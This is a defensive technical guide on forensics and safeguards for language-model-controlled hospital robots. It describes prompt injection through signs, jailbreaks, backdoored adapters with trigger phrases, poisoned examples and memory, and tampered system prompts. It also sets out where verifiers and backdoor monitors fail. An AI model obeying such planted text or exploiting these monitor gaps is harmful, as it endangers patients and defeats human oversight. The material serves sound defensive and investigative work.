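If the delivery robot takes medicine to the storeroom despite these checks, the hospital has to find out why before it puts the robot back to work. It might need to replace the adapter or take down a notice on the wall, depending on which caused the error.

### Stopping the robot and keeping the evidence

Staff should use the robot's stop button or another control that bypasses the planner, because a compromised planner may ignore a spoken "stop". They should then disconnect the robot from the network but, if it is safe, leave its computer running, since switching it off erases the contents of its memory. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that reads this memory on robots running ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2. The tool could detect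 an attack in which an outsider disrupted the robot's behaviour by unregistering one of its programs.

The next step is to copy the following records:

- the complete prompt, including the system prompt, worked examples, retrieved notes and any other robots' observations
- the raw images, audio and range readings, and the text that software extracted from them
- the exact model, adapter and settings, and the model's unedited output
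- the signed mission and the verdict of each check
- the commands that the motor controller received, and the movements that followed
- saved tasks, stored memory and any code that the model wrote

The recording should go back to the start of the job, because a robot may read hostile text many steps before its first wrong action. When Nagaraja and colleagues put hostile text in a single robot's observations, most wordings took a median of 5 to 19 steps to produce the first wrong action. The same wordings usually took no more than one step when placed in the task description.

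Robots can carry a recorder like the one on an aircraft. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for one. The draft has fields for text commands, camera images, the robot's decisions and reasons, and the requested and actual position of each motor. New records overwrite the oldest once the storage is full, so staff need to copy the records soon after an incident.

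The draft is a useful start, but a recorder could comply with it and still be little help after one of these attacks. Apart from times and a checksum, the draft makes all operational data optional, and it has no dedicated field for a language model's full prompt. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can recalculate it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder for software agents that is a closer fit. The recorder stores each action the model proposed, the result of every check, who approved the action and a hash of each document the model retrieved. A hash can show that a document has changed but can't restore the original, so the hospital also has to keep copies of the documents.

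Ordinary debugging logs are weaker evidence. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that nobody can tell from such logs who made each entry, whether the order is correct or whether anything is missing. Their system has each component sign its messages, which matters if the hospital, the robot's maker and the adapter's publisher later blame one another.

### Comparing the records

Some tests don't require running the model again. The quickest is to compare the model's output with the command that the motor controller received. If the model's output was Station 101 but the controller received a command for the storeroom, something changed the command on the way. It could have been an attacker, a translation error or a collision filter.

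A backdoor should produce a match. Xie and Wei-Kocsis assume that their attacker controls neither the ROS 2 software nor its communication channels, because the poisoned model writes the hostile command itself. Jailbreaking and prompt injection also produce a match.

The two copies have to come from opposite ends of the link. If the robot logs the model's answer only after an attacker has altered it, the logged answer will match the motor command. The times matter too, because they are the only sign that a valid command has been replayed. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) describes an attacker who records such a command and sends it again later, when it is no longer safe.

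Investigators should also check the prompt against its sources. Text that supposedly came from the camera should be visible in the image, and the system prompt should match the approved copy. They should check the robot's safety settings in the same way. In a demonstration in *CAI* (2025), an automated security tool examined a MiR-100 mobile industrial robot and found evidence that somebody had disabled its protective stop zones. A robot could have that fault even if its language model were working perfectly.

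### Replaying the incident

The investigators then run the planner disconnected from the motors. They first replay the incident unchanged many times to see how often the error returns. According to Du and Chen, a replay is exact only if the model's weights are fixed, the software that runs it is deterministic and any simulated environment starts from the same random seed. Even running several replays at once can alter the results slightly. With a model hosted by another company, investigators can only compare error rates.

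Dorzhiev saw results vary between runs even with the model's randomness setting at zero. An error that occurs in 10% of replays has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 replays (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so one normal replay does very little to rule out such an error.

If the error returns, the investigators change one thing at a time and put it back before changing the next.

| Change | If the error disappears, this suggests | What it cannot prove |
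|---|---|---|
| Remove the sensed or retrieved text | Prompt injection or a false statement | The text may have been the trigger for a backdoor |
| Restate the order plainly | A jailbreak if the planner now refuses, or a trigger phrase if it now does the job correctly | The model may simply be sensitive to wording |
| Substitute a trusted model | A backdoor in the original model | The trusted model may just be better at resisting the same injection or jailbreak |
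| Restore the approved system prompt and examples | Tampering with the robot's configuration | A genuine update may have caused the error |

The second and third rows are easy to misread. Huang and colleagues report that a robot may behave differently when told to "grab" a ball instead of "pick up" the ball, even with no attacker involved. Swapping the model can also mislead. Dorzhiev's direct-override label worked every time on Llama-3.3-70B and never on Llama-3-8B, though nobody had put a backdoor in either. An investigator who replaced the 70B model with the 8B model would see the error vanish and might wrongly conclude that the larger model had a backdoor.

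The best substitute is therefore as close to the suspect model as possible, such as the same base model with an adapter that the hospital trained itself. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) uses this principle to study attacks, replacing one part of a software agent (its planning, memory or tools) with a compromised version and keeping the rest unchanged. An investigator can do the reverse, replacing each suspect part with a clean one. But if the shared base model contains a backdoor, both versions would make the same error.

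A prompt may contain too many notes to remove one by one. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) describe tools that trace a model's output to the passages most responsible for it. In one test of AttnTrace, a medical-records agent retrieved 50 texts from a memory in which the researchers had planted three malicious ones. Investigators can use such a tool to choose which passages to remove first, but they still need the replay to confirm the effect.

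Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If a notice and a backdoor would each have sent the robot to the storeroom, removing only one doesn't change where it goes. Du and Chen's method considers such causes together and would give each of these two a responsibility of one half. When no single change alters the outcome, investigators should try changes in pairs.

The model may also behave normally in the unchanged replay. The provider may have updated the model, or the recording may lack the trigger. A backdoor that responds to the arm's starting pose or to stones under a robot dog's feet won't activate if the replay contains only text and images. The hospital can't clear the model on that result, so it should repeat the job with the same robot in the same place, keeping people away and limiting the motors to a safe speed.

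### One wrong delivery, three diagnoses

The numbers in this illustrative example are invented. On three different days, the robot leaves a package of medicine in the storeroom. Each time, the model's output matches the motor command and the system prompt matches the approved copy. The investigators replay each incident 20 times under each condition and count how often the planner chooses the storeroom.

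| Replay | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Sensed text removed | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| Order restated plainly | 0 (refuses) | 18 | 0 (goes to Station 101) |
| Trusted adapter on the same base model | 17 | 14 | 0 |

Monday's order came from a porter, who said the delivery was part of a training exercise. The planner refuses a plain request to take the medicine to the storeroom, and the trusted adapter usually accepts the porter's version too, so the diagnosis is jailbreaking. The replay can't show what the porter intended, and there may have been an exercise, so somebody has to ask the ward manager. Either way, the hospital should limit the destinations a porter can authorise.

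On Wednesday, a nurse gave an ordinary order while the notice beside Station 101 was in view. Removing the notice's text from the prompt ends the error, and both adapters usually follow the notice's instruction, so the diagnosis is prompt injection. The hospital should take down the notice and stop text on walls from changing the robot's destination.

If the trusted adapter had ignored the notice, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the notice might have been a trigger. The investigators could test this by changing the destination on the notice to Station 103. If the robot then goes to Station 103, its model is obeying signs in general. If it still goes to the storeroom, the model probably has a backdoor that responds to something else about the notice.

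Friday's order also came from a nurse and included the phrase "cold-chain priority". The error stops when investigators remove either the phrase or the downloaded adapter. They then add the phrase to unrelated orders, such as one to deliver clean linen to Station 102. If the robot takes the linen to the storeroom with the downloaded adapter but not with the trusted one, the evidence for a backdoor is strong.

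It still doesn't prove that somebody planted the response deliberately. Perhaps the adapter's training data came from another hospital that keeps its refrigerators in the storeroom. The publisher's training records might settle this, but the hospital should withdraw the adapter from every robot without waiting for them.

### Classifying the hard cases

Some incidents fit two classes or none. Gong and colleagues assign each risk to the layer where someone introduces it, not the layer where the harm appears. By that rule, a poisoned model belongs to the model layer and a tampered ROS 2 security package to the robot's software supply chain, even if both make the robot hit someone. The layer where the risk was introduced is also the first one to repair.

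| Case | Class | Point of compromise | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples that produce faulty code | Borderline: acts like a backdoor, but the model is unaltered | The prompt's examples and the robot's function library | Replace both and delete code already written |
| Poisoned knowledge base | Prompt injection if the note gives an instruction, context poisoning if it states a false fact | The stored note | Remove the note and restrict who can add others |
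| False range readings | Context poisoning | The sensor or the robot's internal network | Block the source and compare readings with a second sensor |
| Command altered after the model answers | Network attack | The link between model and robot | Authenticate messages in both directions |
| Replaced system prompt | Configuration attack | The management interface | Restore the prompt and require a login |
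| Sign carrying a jailbreak | Prompt injection that uses jailbreaking | The sign | Remove the sign and stop signs from giving orders |

### Poisoned examples and dormant code

Some planners write a short program for each job. Developers show them how with examples in the prompt, each pairing an order with a suitable program. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) poisoned some of these examples without changing the model's weights.

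The Contextual Backdoor Attack has two triggers. The first is a word in the order, such as "slowly", which makes the model write a program that calls a function supplied by the attacker. The function has an innocent name and normally does what the name suggests. The second trigger is a particular object. If it appears in the camera's view while the program runs, the function does something harmful instead.

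A full-sized experimental vehicle was ordered to drive slowly and stop behind a box. It hit the cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the trigger object and in none of ten without it. The recorded camera data showed that the vehicle had recognised the object in the eight runs with a collision but not in the other two. This shows why raw sensor records matter, although the researchers already knew which object to look for.

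Reading the program may not reveal the fault. In a separate image-reasoning task, five Python developers reviewed 20 of the faulty programs and found nothing suspicious because they couldn't see the code inside the attacker's function. When they could see all the code, they detected 65% of them, taking an average of 15.4 minutes each. Investigators therefore need a copy of the robot's function library as well as the program.

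The classification of this attack is disputed. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in language models, calls it a backdoor. Huang and colleagues do too, but they also describe it as prompt injection. It is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because the model itself is intact. It isn't ordinary prompt injection either, because the model is supposed to learn from the examples.

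The disagreement matters less once the investigators know what to replace. The attack worked on GPT-3.5, Davinci-002 and Gemini, so a new model given the same examples could well write the same faulty code. Adding clean examples isn't enough, since eight of them reduced the attack success rate in the image task only from 95% to 81%. The hospital has to remove the poisoned examples and the attacker's function, then delete any programs the planner has saved, because those can still run after the prompt is clean.

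A replay also has to cover both stages. Investigators should have the planner generate the program again with and without the suspect word, then run the original program in a simulator with and without the object.

### Poisoned notes

A stored note can mislead an unaltered model, so the diagnosis depends on what the note contains. *AttnTrace* calls one such attack on an agent's memory a backdoor because a trigger in the user's request activates it, but replacing the model would leave the malicious text in the memory. BALD's knowledge-base attack could be mistaken for prompt injection, because an accurate note contains the trigger for a poisoned model. Deleting that note removes one source of the trigger, but the hospital also has to replace the model.

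*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) shows why "poisoned knowledge base" is not a complete diagnosis. In its example, a research program gives a wrong answer on one task. The analyst can use the program's log to rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, which leaves the knowledge base. But the knowledge base may hold hundreds of documents, and the log doesn't record which function loaded the bad one, so the analyst still has 1,518 possible function calls to inspect.

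The right function call to look for is the one that first brought the malicious content into the program, which Cai and colleagues call the *compromise entry point*. If the log includes that call's inputs, the administrator can identify and delete the exact file. If it doesn't, the developers at least learn where to add logging. Their tool, Origin, found the entry point in all eight test incidents, though these involved software agents with fixed workflows and no robots.

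They also note that poisoning and the harm it causes often happen in separate runs. For example, the log of a Friday delivery may show the robot retrieving a false note that somebody added in March, so investigators also need the knowledge base's editing history.

### False readings and altered messages

Tests on the model can all miss false range readings, because a trusted model given the same readings would also steer the robot away from the reported obstacle. As Dorzhiev observes, a monitor that allows only commands approved by the model will also allow this movement. Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the range-sensor stream, such as a camera image of an empty corridor.

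If an unauthorised program published the readings, the right fix is to authenticate ROS 2 messages. Authentication is not enough if the attacker manipulated what the sensor itself detected, because it doesn't establish that the data matches the robot's physical state (*Seeing is Not Believing*, 2026).

Interception can alter messages to or from the model. *From Prompts to Motors* (Shaikh, Varol and Virkki, 2025) tested it on a commercial vacuum robot that the researchers had connected to ChatGPT. Two of the four attacks inserted instructions into what the model received, and the other two altered what it sent back. The attacker could override motor commands and give the user false reports of what the robot was doing.

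The first pair is prompt injection delivered through a network attack, while the second bypasses the model altogether. Encrypting and authenticating the link addresses both, whereas a filter for hostile text could stop only the first. Little research addresses the problem. Liu and colleagues found that only 2 of 61 defence records cover middleware, networks and external services. They recommend signed messages and verified identities for both the robot and the cloud model.

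False reports can also mislead an investigation. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describes an attacker who changes the robot's status messages on their way to the planner. The planner's log might then record that the package reached Station 101, while the wheel and position records stored on the robot would show that it didn't.

### A replaced system prompt

*Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that could easily be mistaken for a backdoor. Anyone on the same network as the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot, could replace its system prompt through a management interface that required no login. The researchers did this from the robot's host computer and from another device, and the robot began answering in French or Spanish, following the new prompts. The change took less than two seconds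 and could survive a restart.

Eleven handwritten attempts to manipulate the robot through conversation had all failed. These are too few to show that the model resists prompt injection in general, but their failure shows that the attack on the configuration didn't depend on getting past the model's defences.

In a hospital, staff would see legitimate orders, an ordinary corridor and an error that returned after every restart. Replacing the model wouldn't help, because the new one would receive the same malicious prompt. Comparing the prompt with the approved copy would immediately reveal the problem. The hospital would then have to restore the prompt and secure the interface, or the attacker could change the prompt again. The interface's missing login may be a common weakness. Of 11 similar public applications whose source code the researchers could verify, 10 also lacked a login.

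### A sign that carries a jailbreak

Suppose a visitor puts up a sign that describes a fictional emergency to get the robot to block a fire exit. This is prompt injection, because the visitor has no authority over the robot. It is also a jailbreak, because the sign has to overcome the planner's refusal to do something dangerous.

Two more replays help separate the failures. In the first, the investigators replace the sign's wording with a harmless instruction, such as leaving the package at Station 103. If the planner obeys, it follows instructions it reads on signs. In the second, they enter the original wording as an authorised user's order. If the planner obeys that too, it is also poor at refusing harmful orders.

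The second replay is less conclusive because moving text to another part of the prompt can change its effect. In Nagaraja and colleagues' tests, a plain instruction to break two objects achieved 20% of the attacker's goals when it appeared in a robot's observations and 50% when it appeared in the task. There were only five runs of each, but the difference is probably because all the planner's modules read the task, while only the module that chooses actions reads the observations.

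The hospital should first stop signs from changing the robot's mission, which blocks both this sign and one that politely redirects a package. The hospital should then strengthen the robot's refusals, because a porter could type the same fictional emergency as an order.

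## Choosing, combining and testing defences

A hospital can use the evidence from an incident to work out what to repair, but it has to choose defences beforehand, without knowing which attack will come. It therefore matters how well each defence works against attacks it wasn't designed for.

### Does each attack need its own defence?

In their January 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues pair jailbreaking with plan verification, backdoors with supply-chain assurance, and prompt injection with input validation. They conclude that a single defence for all three is infeasible, and that a defence must match the point where the attack compromises the system. They also argue that backdoor defences have to act before or during the model's installation.

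The pairing is a good guide to repairs, since taking down notices doesn't fix a poisoned adapter. But a defence can contain an attack without repairing its cause. A hospital that used only the paired defence against the "cold-chain priority" backdoor would scan its adapter, and if the scan missed the backdoor, the hospital would have no other protection. An authorisation check would still reject the trip to the storeroom, because the storeroom isn't in the signed mission.

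Two backdoor defences published after the survey can act during operation, so the claim about when such defences must act is too strong. The second-model verifier blocks most triggered commands, and TrustVLA can cover up a visible trigger before the robot acts on it. Neither removes the backdoor, so the hospital still needs to check the model file.

Huang and colleagues are right that no single defence is enough, because every check on actions has a blind spot. The movement rule that Zhang and colleagues built for a robot searching for a red can is a simple example. The rule allows a move of distance d only if this holds for every direction θ within a set angle of the robot's heading:

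l(θ) − |d| ≥ margin

Here l(θ) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. With an obstacle 1.2 metres ahead and a margin of 0.5 metres, the robot may move 0.6 metres but not 0.8. The rule protects people equally well whether a jailbreak, a notice or a backdoor produced the command. But it doesn't check turns or stops, which Zhang and colleagues consider inherently safe. The ROS 2 backdoor makes the robot turn left, and false safety warnings make it stop, so the rule would block neither attack. False range readings could also defeat the check on forward moves.

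More elaborate checks have gaps too. Huang and colleagues point out that logical rules for checking plans don't cover the robot's continuous motion, and that collision filters operate separately from the model's reasoning. An arm could therefore spill a drug while following an approved plan, or hand over the wrong bottle without hitting anything.

### Defences compared

The figures below come from different experiments and measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the defences. RoboGuard's result is the share of attempts in which an unsafe plan got through, the verifier's is the share of attempts that ended in the wrong turn, and TrustVLA's is the share of task success lost to the trigger.

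| Defence | Point of action | Measured effect | Delay | Cost to ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter weight scan | Model file, before installation | Backdoors: Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues classified every test adapter correctly | None during operation | No clean adapter rejected in that test |
| Filter for labels and speech | Text entering the prompt | Prompt injection: 58 of 570 disguised attempts succeeded in Dorzhiev's test | A second model call, for suspicious text only | Blocked 0 of 20 harmless commands |
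| RoboGuard | Readable plan | Jailbreaking: attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92.3% to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see everything, in tests by Ravichandran and colleagues | One model call per check | Blocked no harmless tasks in those tests |
| AuthGuard-R | Each action before execution | Prompt injection: rejected all 109 unauthorised actions in tests by Chepuri and Srivastava | No model call if commands are structured | An operator must confirm and sign each mission |
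| Second-model verifier | Structured command | Backdoor: ASR fell from 83% to about 20% in tests by Xie and Wei-Kocsis | Total rose from under 1 second to 8–9 seconds | Accuracy stayed about the same |
| TrustVLA | Internal signals and camera image | Visual backdoors: ASR fell from 100% to 7.0% (BadVLA) and 2.2% (INFUSE) in tests by Fu and colleagues | 6–21 milliseconds per decision in clean runs | No false alarms in 2,000 clean runs, but many in a later retest |
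| TMT | Internal signals | Backdoors: detected 73.6–100% of triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks | Alarm came up to 5.68 decisions late on average | False alarms in 0–8.57% of clean runs |
| AEGIS | Each arm movement | No attacker: collision-free runs rose from 17.1% to 68.9% in tests by Hu and colleagues | 0.36 milliseconds | Completed more tasks overall, but fewer of the longest ones |

Each result also depends on conditions that an attacker, or an ordinary change in the hospital, could remove.

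| Defence | Assumptions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weight scan | Tampering leaves recognisable marks in the weights | Backdoors in the base model, or trained in an unusual way |
| Filter for labels and speech | Hostile text resembles the patterns in the rules | New wording and false range readings |
| RoboGuard | The map is accurate and the rules suit the building | Safe actions that nobody authorised |
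| AuthGuard-R | The keys, clock, position data and checking code are sound | Missions that are dangerous, too broad or wrong |
| Second-model verifier | The order is specific and the verifier is clean | Jailbreaks, because the command matches the order |
| TrustVLA | The trigger is small and visible, and the operator can read the model's internal signals | Trigger phrases, starting poses and changes to the whole scene |
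| TMT | The operator has already caught the backdoor during a familiar task | Harm done before the alarm |
| AEGIS | The vision software finds the right obstacle | Wrong objects, wrong destinations and collisions with the rest of the arm |

The retest of TrustVLA shows why a detection rate is meaningless without a false alarm rate. In *TMT*, TrustVLA detected 18% of runs with the GoBA trigger but also raised an alarm in 51% of clean runs, so an alarm was more likely when there was no attack. *TMT* adapted TrustVLA for its comparison, which may explain part of the poor result, but zero false alarms in one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

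### Adding a second verifier

If one verifier cuts the ASR from 83% to 20%, it's tempting to add another. The first lets through 20 ÷ 83, or about 24%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With two verifiers:

ASR = 83% × P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second verifier also misses 24% of attacks, independently of the first, the ASR falls to 83% × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 4.8%. If it misses exactly the same attacks as the first, the ASR stays at 20%. If it catches half of the attacks the first missed, the ASR is 10%.

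Two language models probably won't make independent mistakes, since a vague order gives both little to check against. Huang and colleagues warn that existing systems with several models rely heavily on one model family. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used Llama-3-8B as the verifier, and two of their four backdoored planners were also built on Llama models. An attacker who can test commands against both verifiers will keep the ones that pass both, which makes the verifiers' mistakes overlap even more.

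The only way to know how much the two verifiers' failures overlap is to run both on the same attacks and count the ones they both miss. A hospital would probably gain more from a check that works differently, such as ordinary code that compares the command with a signed mission.

The second verifier also has drawbacks. If each verifier wrongly blocks 3% of normal commands, and the mistakes are independent, together they block almost 6%. Running two such verifiers one after the other would take roughly 16 seconds. Running them at the same time would avoid most of the extra delay but require more computing hardware.

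### An order of adoption for three robots

Nobody has tested any of these combinations as a whole. The order of the defences depends on what an attacker could otherwise bypass, what the operator can access, and how much harm the robot could do while a check runs.

For a delivery robot whose planner runs in the cloud, a hospital should adopt defences in this order:

1. Install a stop button and a distance sensor that act on the motors without using the planner. Authenticate the cloud link and the robot's ROS 2 messages, since an attacker who can send motor commands directly doesn't need to get past any other defence.
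2. Add signed missions and an authorisation check on the robot. This covers both the false notice and the storeroom backdoor, and it doesn't need access to the cloud model's internal signals.
3. Add a safety check with rules written for the hospital's own wards. Chepuri and Srivastava put authorisation first so that the robot doesn't spend time analysing the safety of actions it isn't allowed to take. This would save money here, because each RoboGuard check uses about 4,300 tokens (the units of text that a model processes).
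4. Filter incoming text and choose a planner that resists planted instructions. The authorisation check already blocks the resulting actions, but every blocked action can leave a robot waiting in a corridor.
5. Require the cloud provider to announce changes to the model, and repeat the tests after each one.

The hospital can add the filter earlier if it is cheap, but shouldn't let the robot carry medicine until the first three steps are complete.

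An arm running a downloaded vision-language-action model (VLA) needs a different order, because it gives RoboGuard, AuthGuard-R and the verifier no plan or command to read:

1. Limit its speed, force and reach with hardware or simple software that takes no input from the VLA. Keep people out of its reach during testing.
2. Check the model's source and signature, scan any adapter, and reject files with an unclear history.
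3. Check each order before the VLA receives it, and check the result afterwards, for example by scanning the barcode on the medicine.
4. Record clean runs of every task the arm will do, then use them to set up a monitor. Stop the arm when the monitor raises an alarm.
5. Add a collision filter such as AEGIS, after testing it on the arm's longest tasks.

With clean runs from every task instead of three, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA runs and all DropVLA runs, with false alarms in 0.6% and 1.25% of clean runs respectively. Staff should therefore record new clean runs, as in step 4, whenever the arm gets a new task.

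A robot may need more than one monitor. In the *TMT* comparison on a real arm, TrustVLA detected none of the GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 8.3% of the clean ones. The emergency stop also has to suit the task. For example, an arm holding a knife should stop moving but keep its grip.

For a fleet whose robots share a prompt, the first step is to give each robot its own model call. This stopped most of the spread of attacks between robots in Nagaraja and colleagues' tests, but a fleet of 20 robots would need 20 calls where one might have been enough. If that is too expensive, the operator can group robots that work in similar places and keep those in public areas separate.

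Each robot also needs its own signed mission. If one robot reads a notice that leads the planner to give a teammate a harmful task, the teammate's authorisation check should reject the task. The operator should then restrict the shared memory, so that text one robot has read on a wall can't later be passed to all of them as a trusted note.

A shared adapter is a further risk, because a backdoor in it would be in every robot. Installing updates on a few robots first limits how many a backdoor can affect, although it won't reveal a dormant one. If something goes wrong, the hospital still has robots it can use and a known version for comparison.

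### Designing tests that a useless robot would fail

Yeke and colleagues use pairs of orders, one harmful and one harmless. This is a good model for testing defences because a robot that refuses everything can't pass. They wrote five pairs by hand for each type of harm and made sure that the robot could physically carry out both orders. For theft, one harmless order is to return a lost item to security.

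The same approach works for the other attacks. These pairs would suit the delivery robot:

| Attack | Hostile test | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | A porter invents a training exercise to send medicine to the storeroom | A pharmacist with the right authority orders a delivery there |
| Prompt injection | An unsigned notice redirects packages to Station 103 | The operator signs a new mission for Station 103 |
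| Backdoor | An order contains the trigger phrase, and the model has a known backdoor | The same order goes to a clean model, and the backdoored model gets an order without the phrase |
| Context poisoning | False readings show a blocked corridor | A trolley really blocks the corridor |

The second row follows a proposal by Chepuri and Srivastava, who point out that a defence could block every false update by rejecting all changes. The backdoor test needs two counterparts because the phrase might confuse even a clean model. The testers also need a model they know has a backdoor, which they should keep in a simulator and never install on a working robot.

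The attacks should be adaptive, so the testers have to tell the attackers how the defence works and let them try again after each failure. In the adaptive tests of RoboGuard, each attack used 15 model queries and about 20,000 to 53,000 tokens, roughly 5 to 12 times as many tokens as one RoboGuard check. This isn't much of a burden for attackers, because they can reuse a successful prompt while the hospital has to pay for every check, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe it as an extra burden. Testers should keep increasing the attackers' budget until the ASR stops rising, or at least report the budget at which they stopped.

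They should also test the software the robot will actually run. Dorzhiev's first test used a simplified copy of the filter, which let through about five times as many attempts as the real one. A simplified copy could just as easily have made the filter look better than it was.

Chepuri and Srivastava recommend measuring safety, authorisation and useful task completion separately. For each trial, a hospital should record whether the planner accepted the order, whether the checks allowed the command, what the robot physically did, and whether the package reached the right person. It should also record delays and requests for human help. Dangerous trials can use dummies and harmless liquids, as long as they use the robot's own sensors and motors.

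How to fix a defence depends on why it failed. For example, more clean data might help if TrustVLA missed a trigger, but it wouldn't repair a badly reconstructed image.

### How much a small test can prove

An attack that succeeds in five out of five attempts may have a true success rate as low as 55% (one-sided 95% bound). At that rate, five attempts would all succeed about 5% of the time. Dorzhiev's attack on DeepSeek succeeded in five runs out of five, but its success rate after 100 runs was 61% (95% interval 51% to 71%).

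The same calculation applies to results with no failures. The filter raised no false alarms in 20 commands, which is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14). RoboGuard allowed all ten harmless tasks in its physical trials, which is consistent with wrongly blocking up to 26% of such tasks. To show with the same confidence that a false alarm rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 attack-free runs with no alarms.

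For results between zero and 100%, testers can use a Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. With TrustVLA, the backdoored arm completed the strawberry task in 15 of 30 triggered runs (95% interval 33% to 67%). With neither the trigger nor the defence, it completed 17 of 30 (39% to 73%). The trial is too small to show whether TrustVLA fully restored the arm's normal performance.

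These calculations assume the trials are independent, and repeated trials of the same attack often aren't. If Dorzhiev's 570 attempts were independent, the filter's failure rate would have an interval of about 8% to 13%. But the attempts were 19 labels repeated 30 times each, and two labels caused all the failures. Counting labels instead of attempts gives 2 failures in 19, with an exact 95% interval of 1% to 33%. Even this assumes the 19 labels are a fair sample of what attackers would write. Testers should spend most of their effort on new wordings, scenes and tasks, repeating each only enough to see whether the result is stable.

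### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Its section on protection against corruption, 1.1.9 in Annex III, sets several requirements for manufacturers:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- Manufacturers must adequately protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The same applies to hardware that carries signals or data relevant to accessing that software.
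- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easy to obtain.
- The machine must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration.

Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. It requires a log of interventions and new safety software versions that remains available for five years after each upload.

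A robot with an unprotected ROS 2 network or a management interface without a login would have trouble meeting these requirements if an attacker could use either one to make it dangerous. It is less clear how the requirements apply to a planted notice, because the notice changes no software. The requirement to withstand malicious attempts seems to fit better than the one on corruption. Neither clearly requires an authorisation check, since a robot can take medicine to the wrong room without creating the kind of hazard that machinery law usually covers.

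The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, but a hospital that makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the part affected by the change. Installing an adapter that the manufacturer didn't plan for could qualify if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and if the robot needs significant new protective measures as a result. The hospital should settle this with the manufacturer before installing the adapter. Robots already on the EU market under the older Machinery Directive don't have to meet the new requirements, so a hospital buying a robot in early 2027 should ask which rules it was built to.
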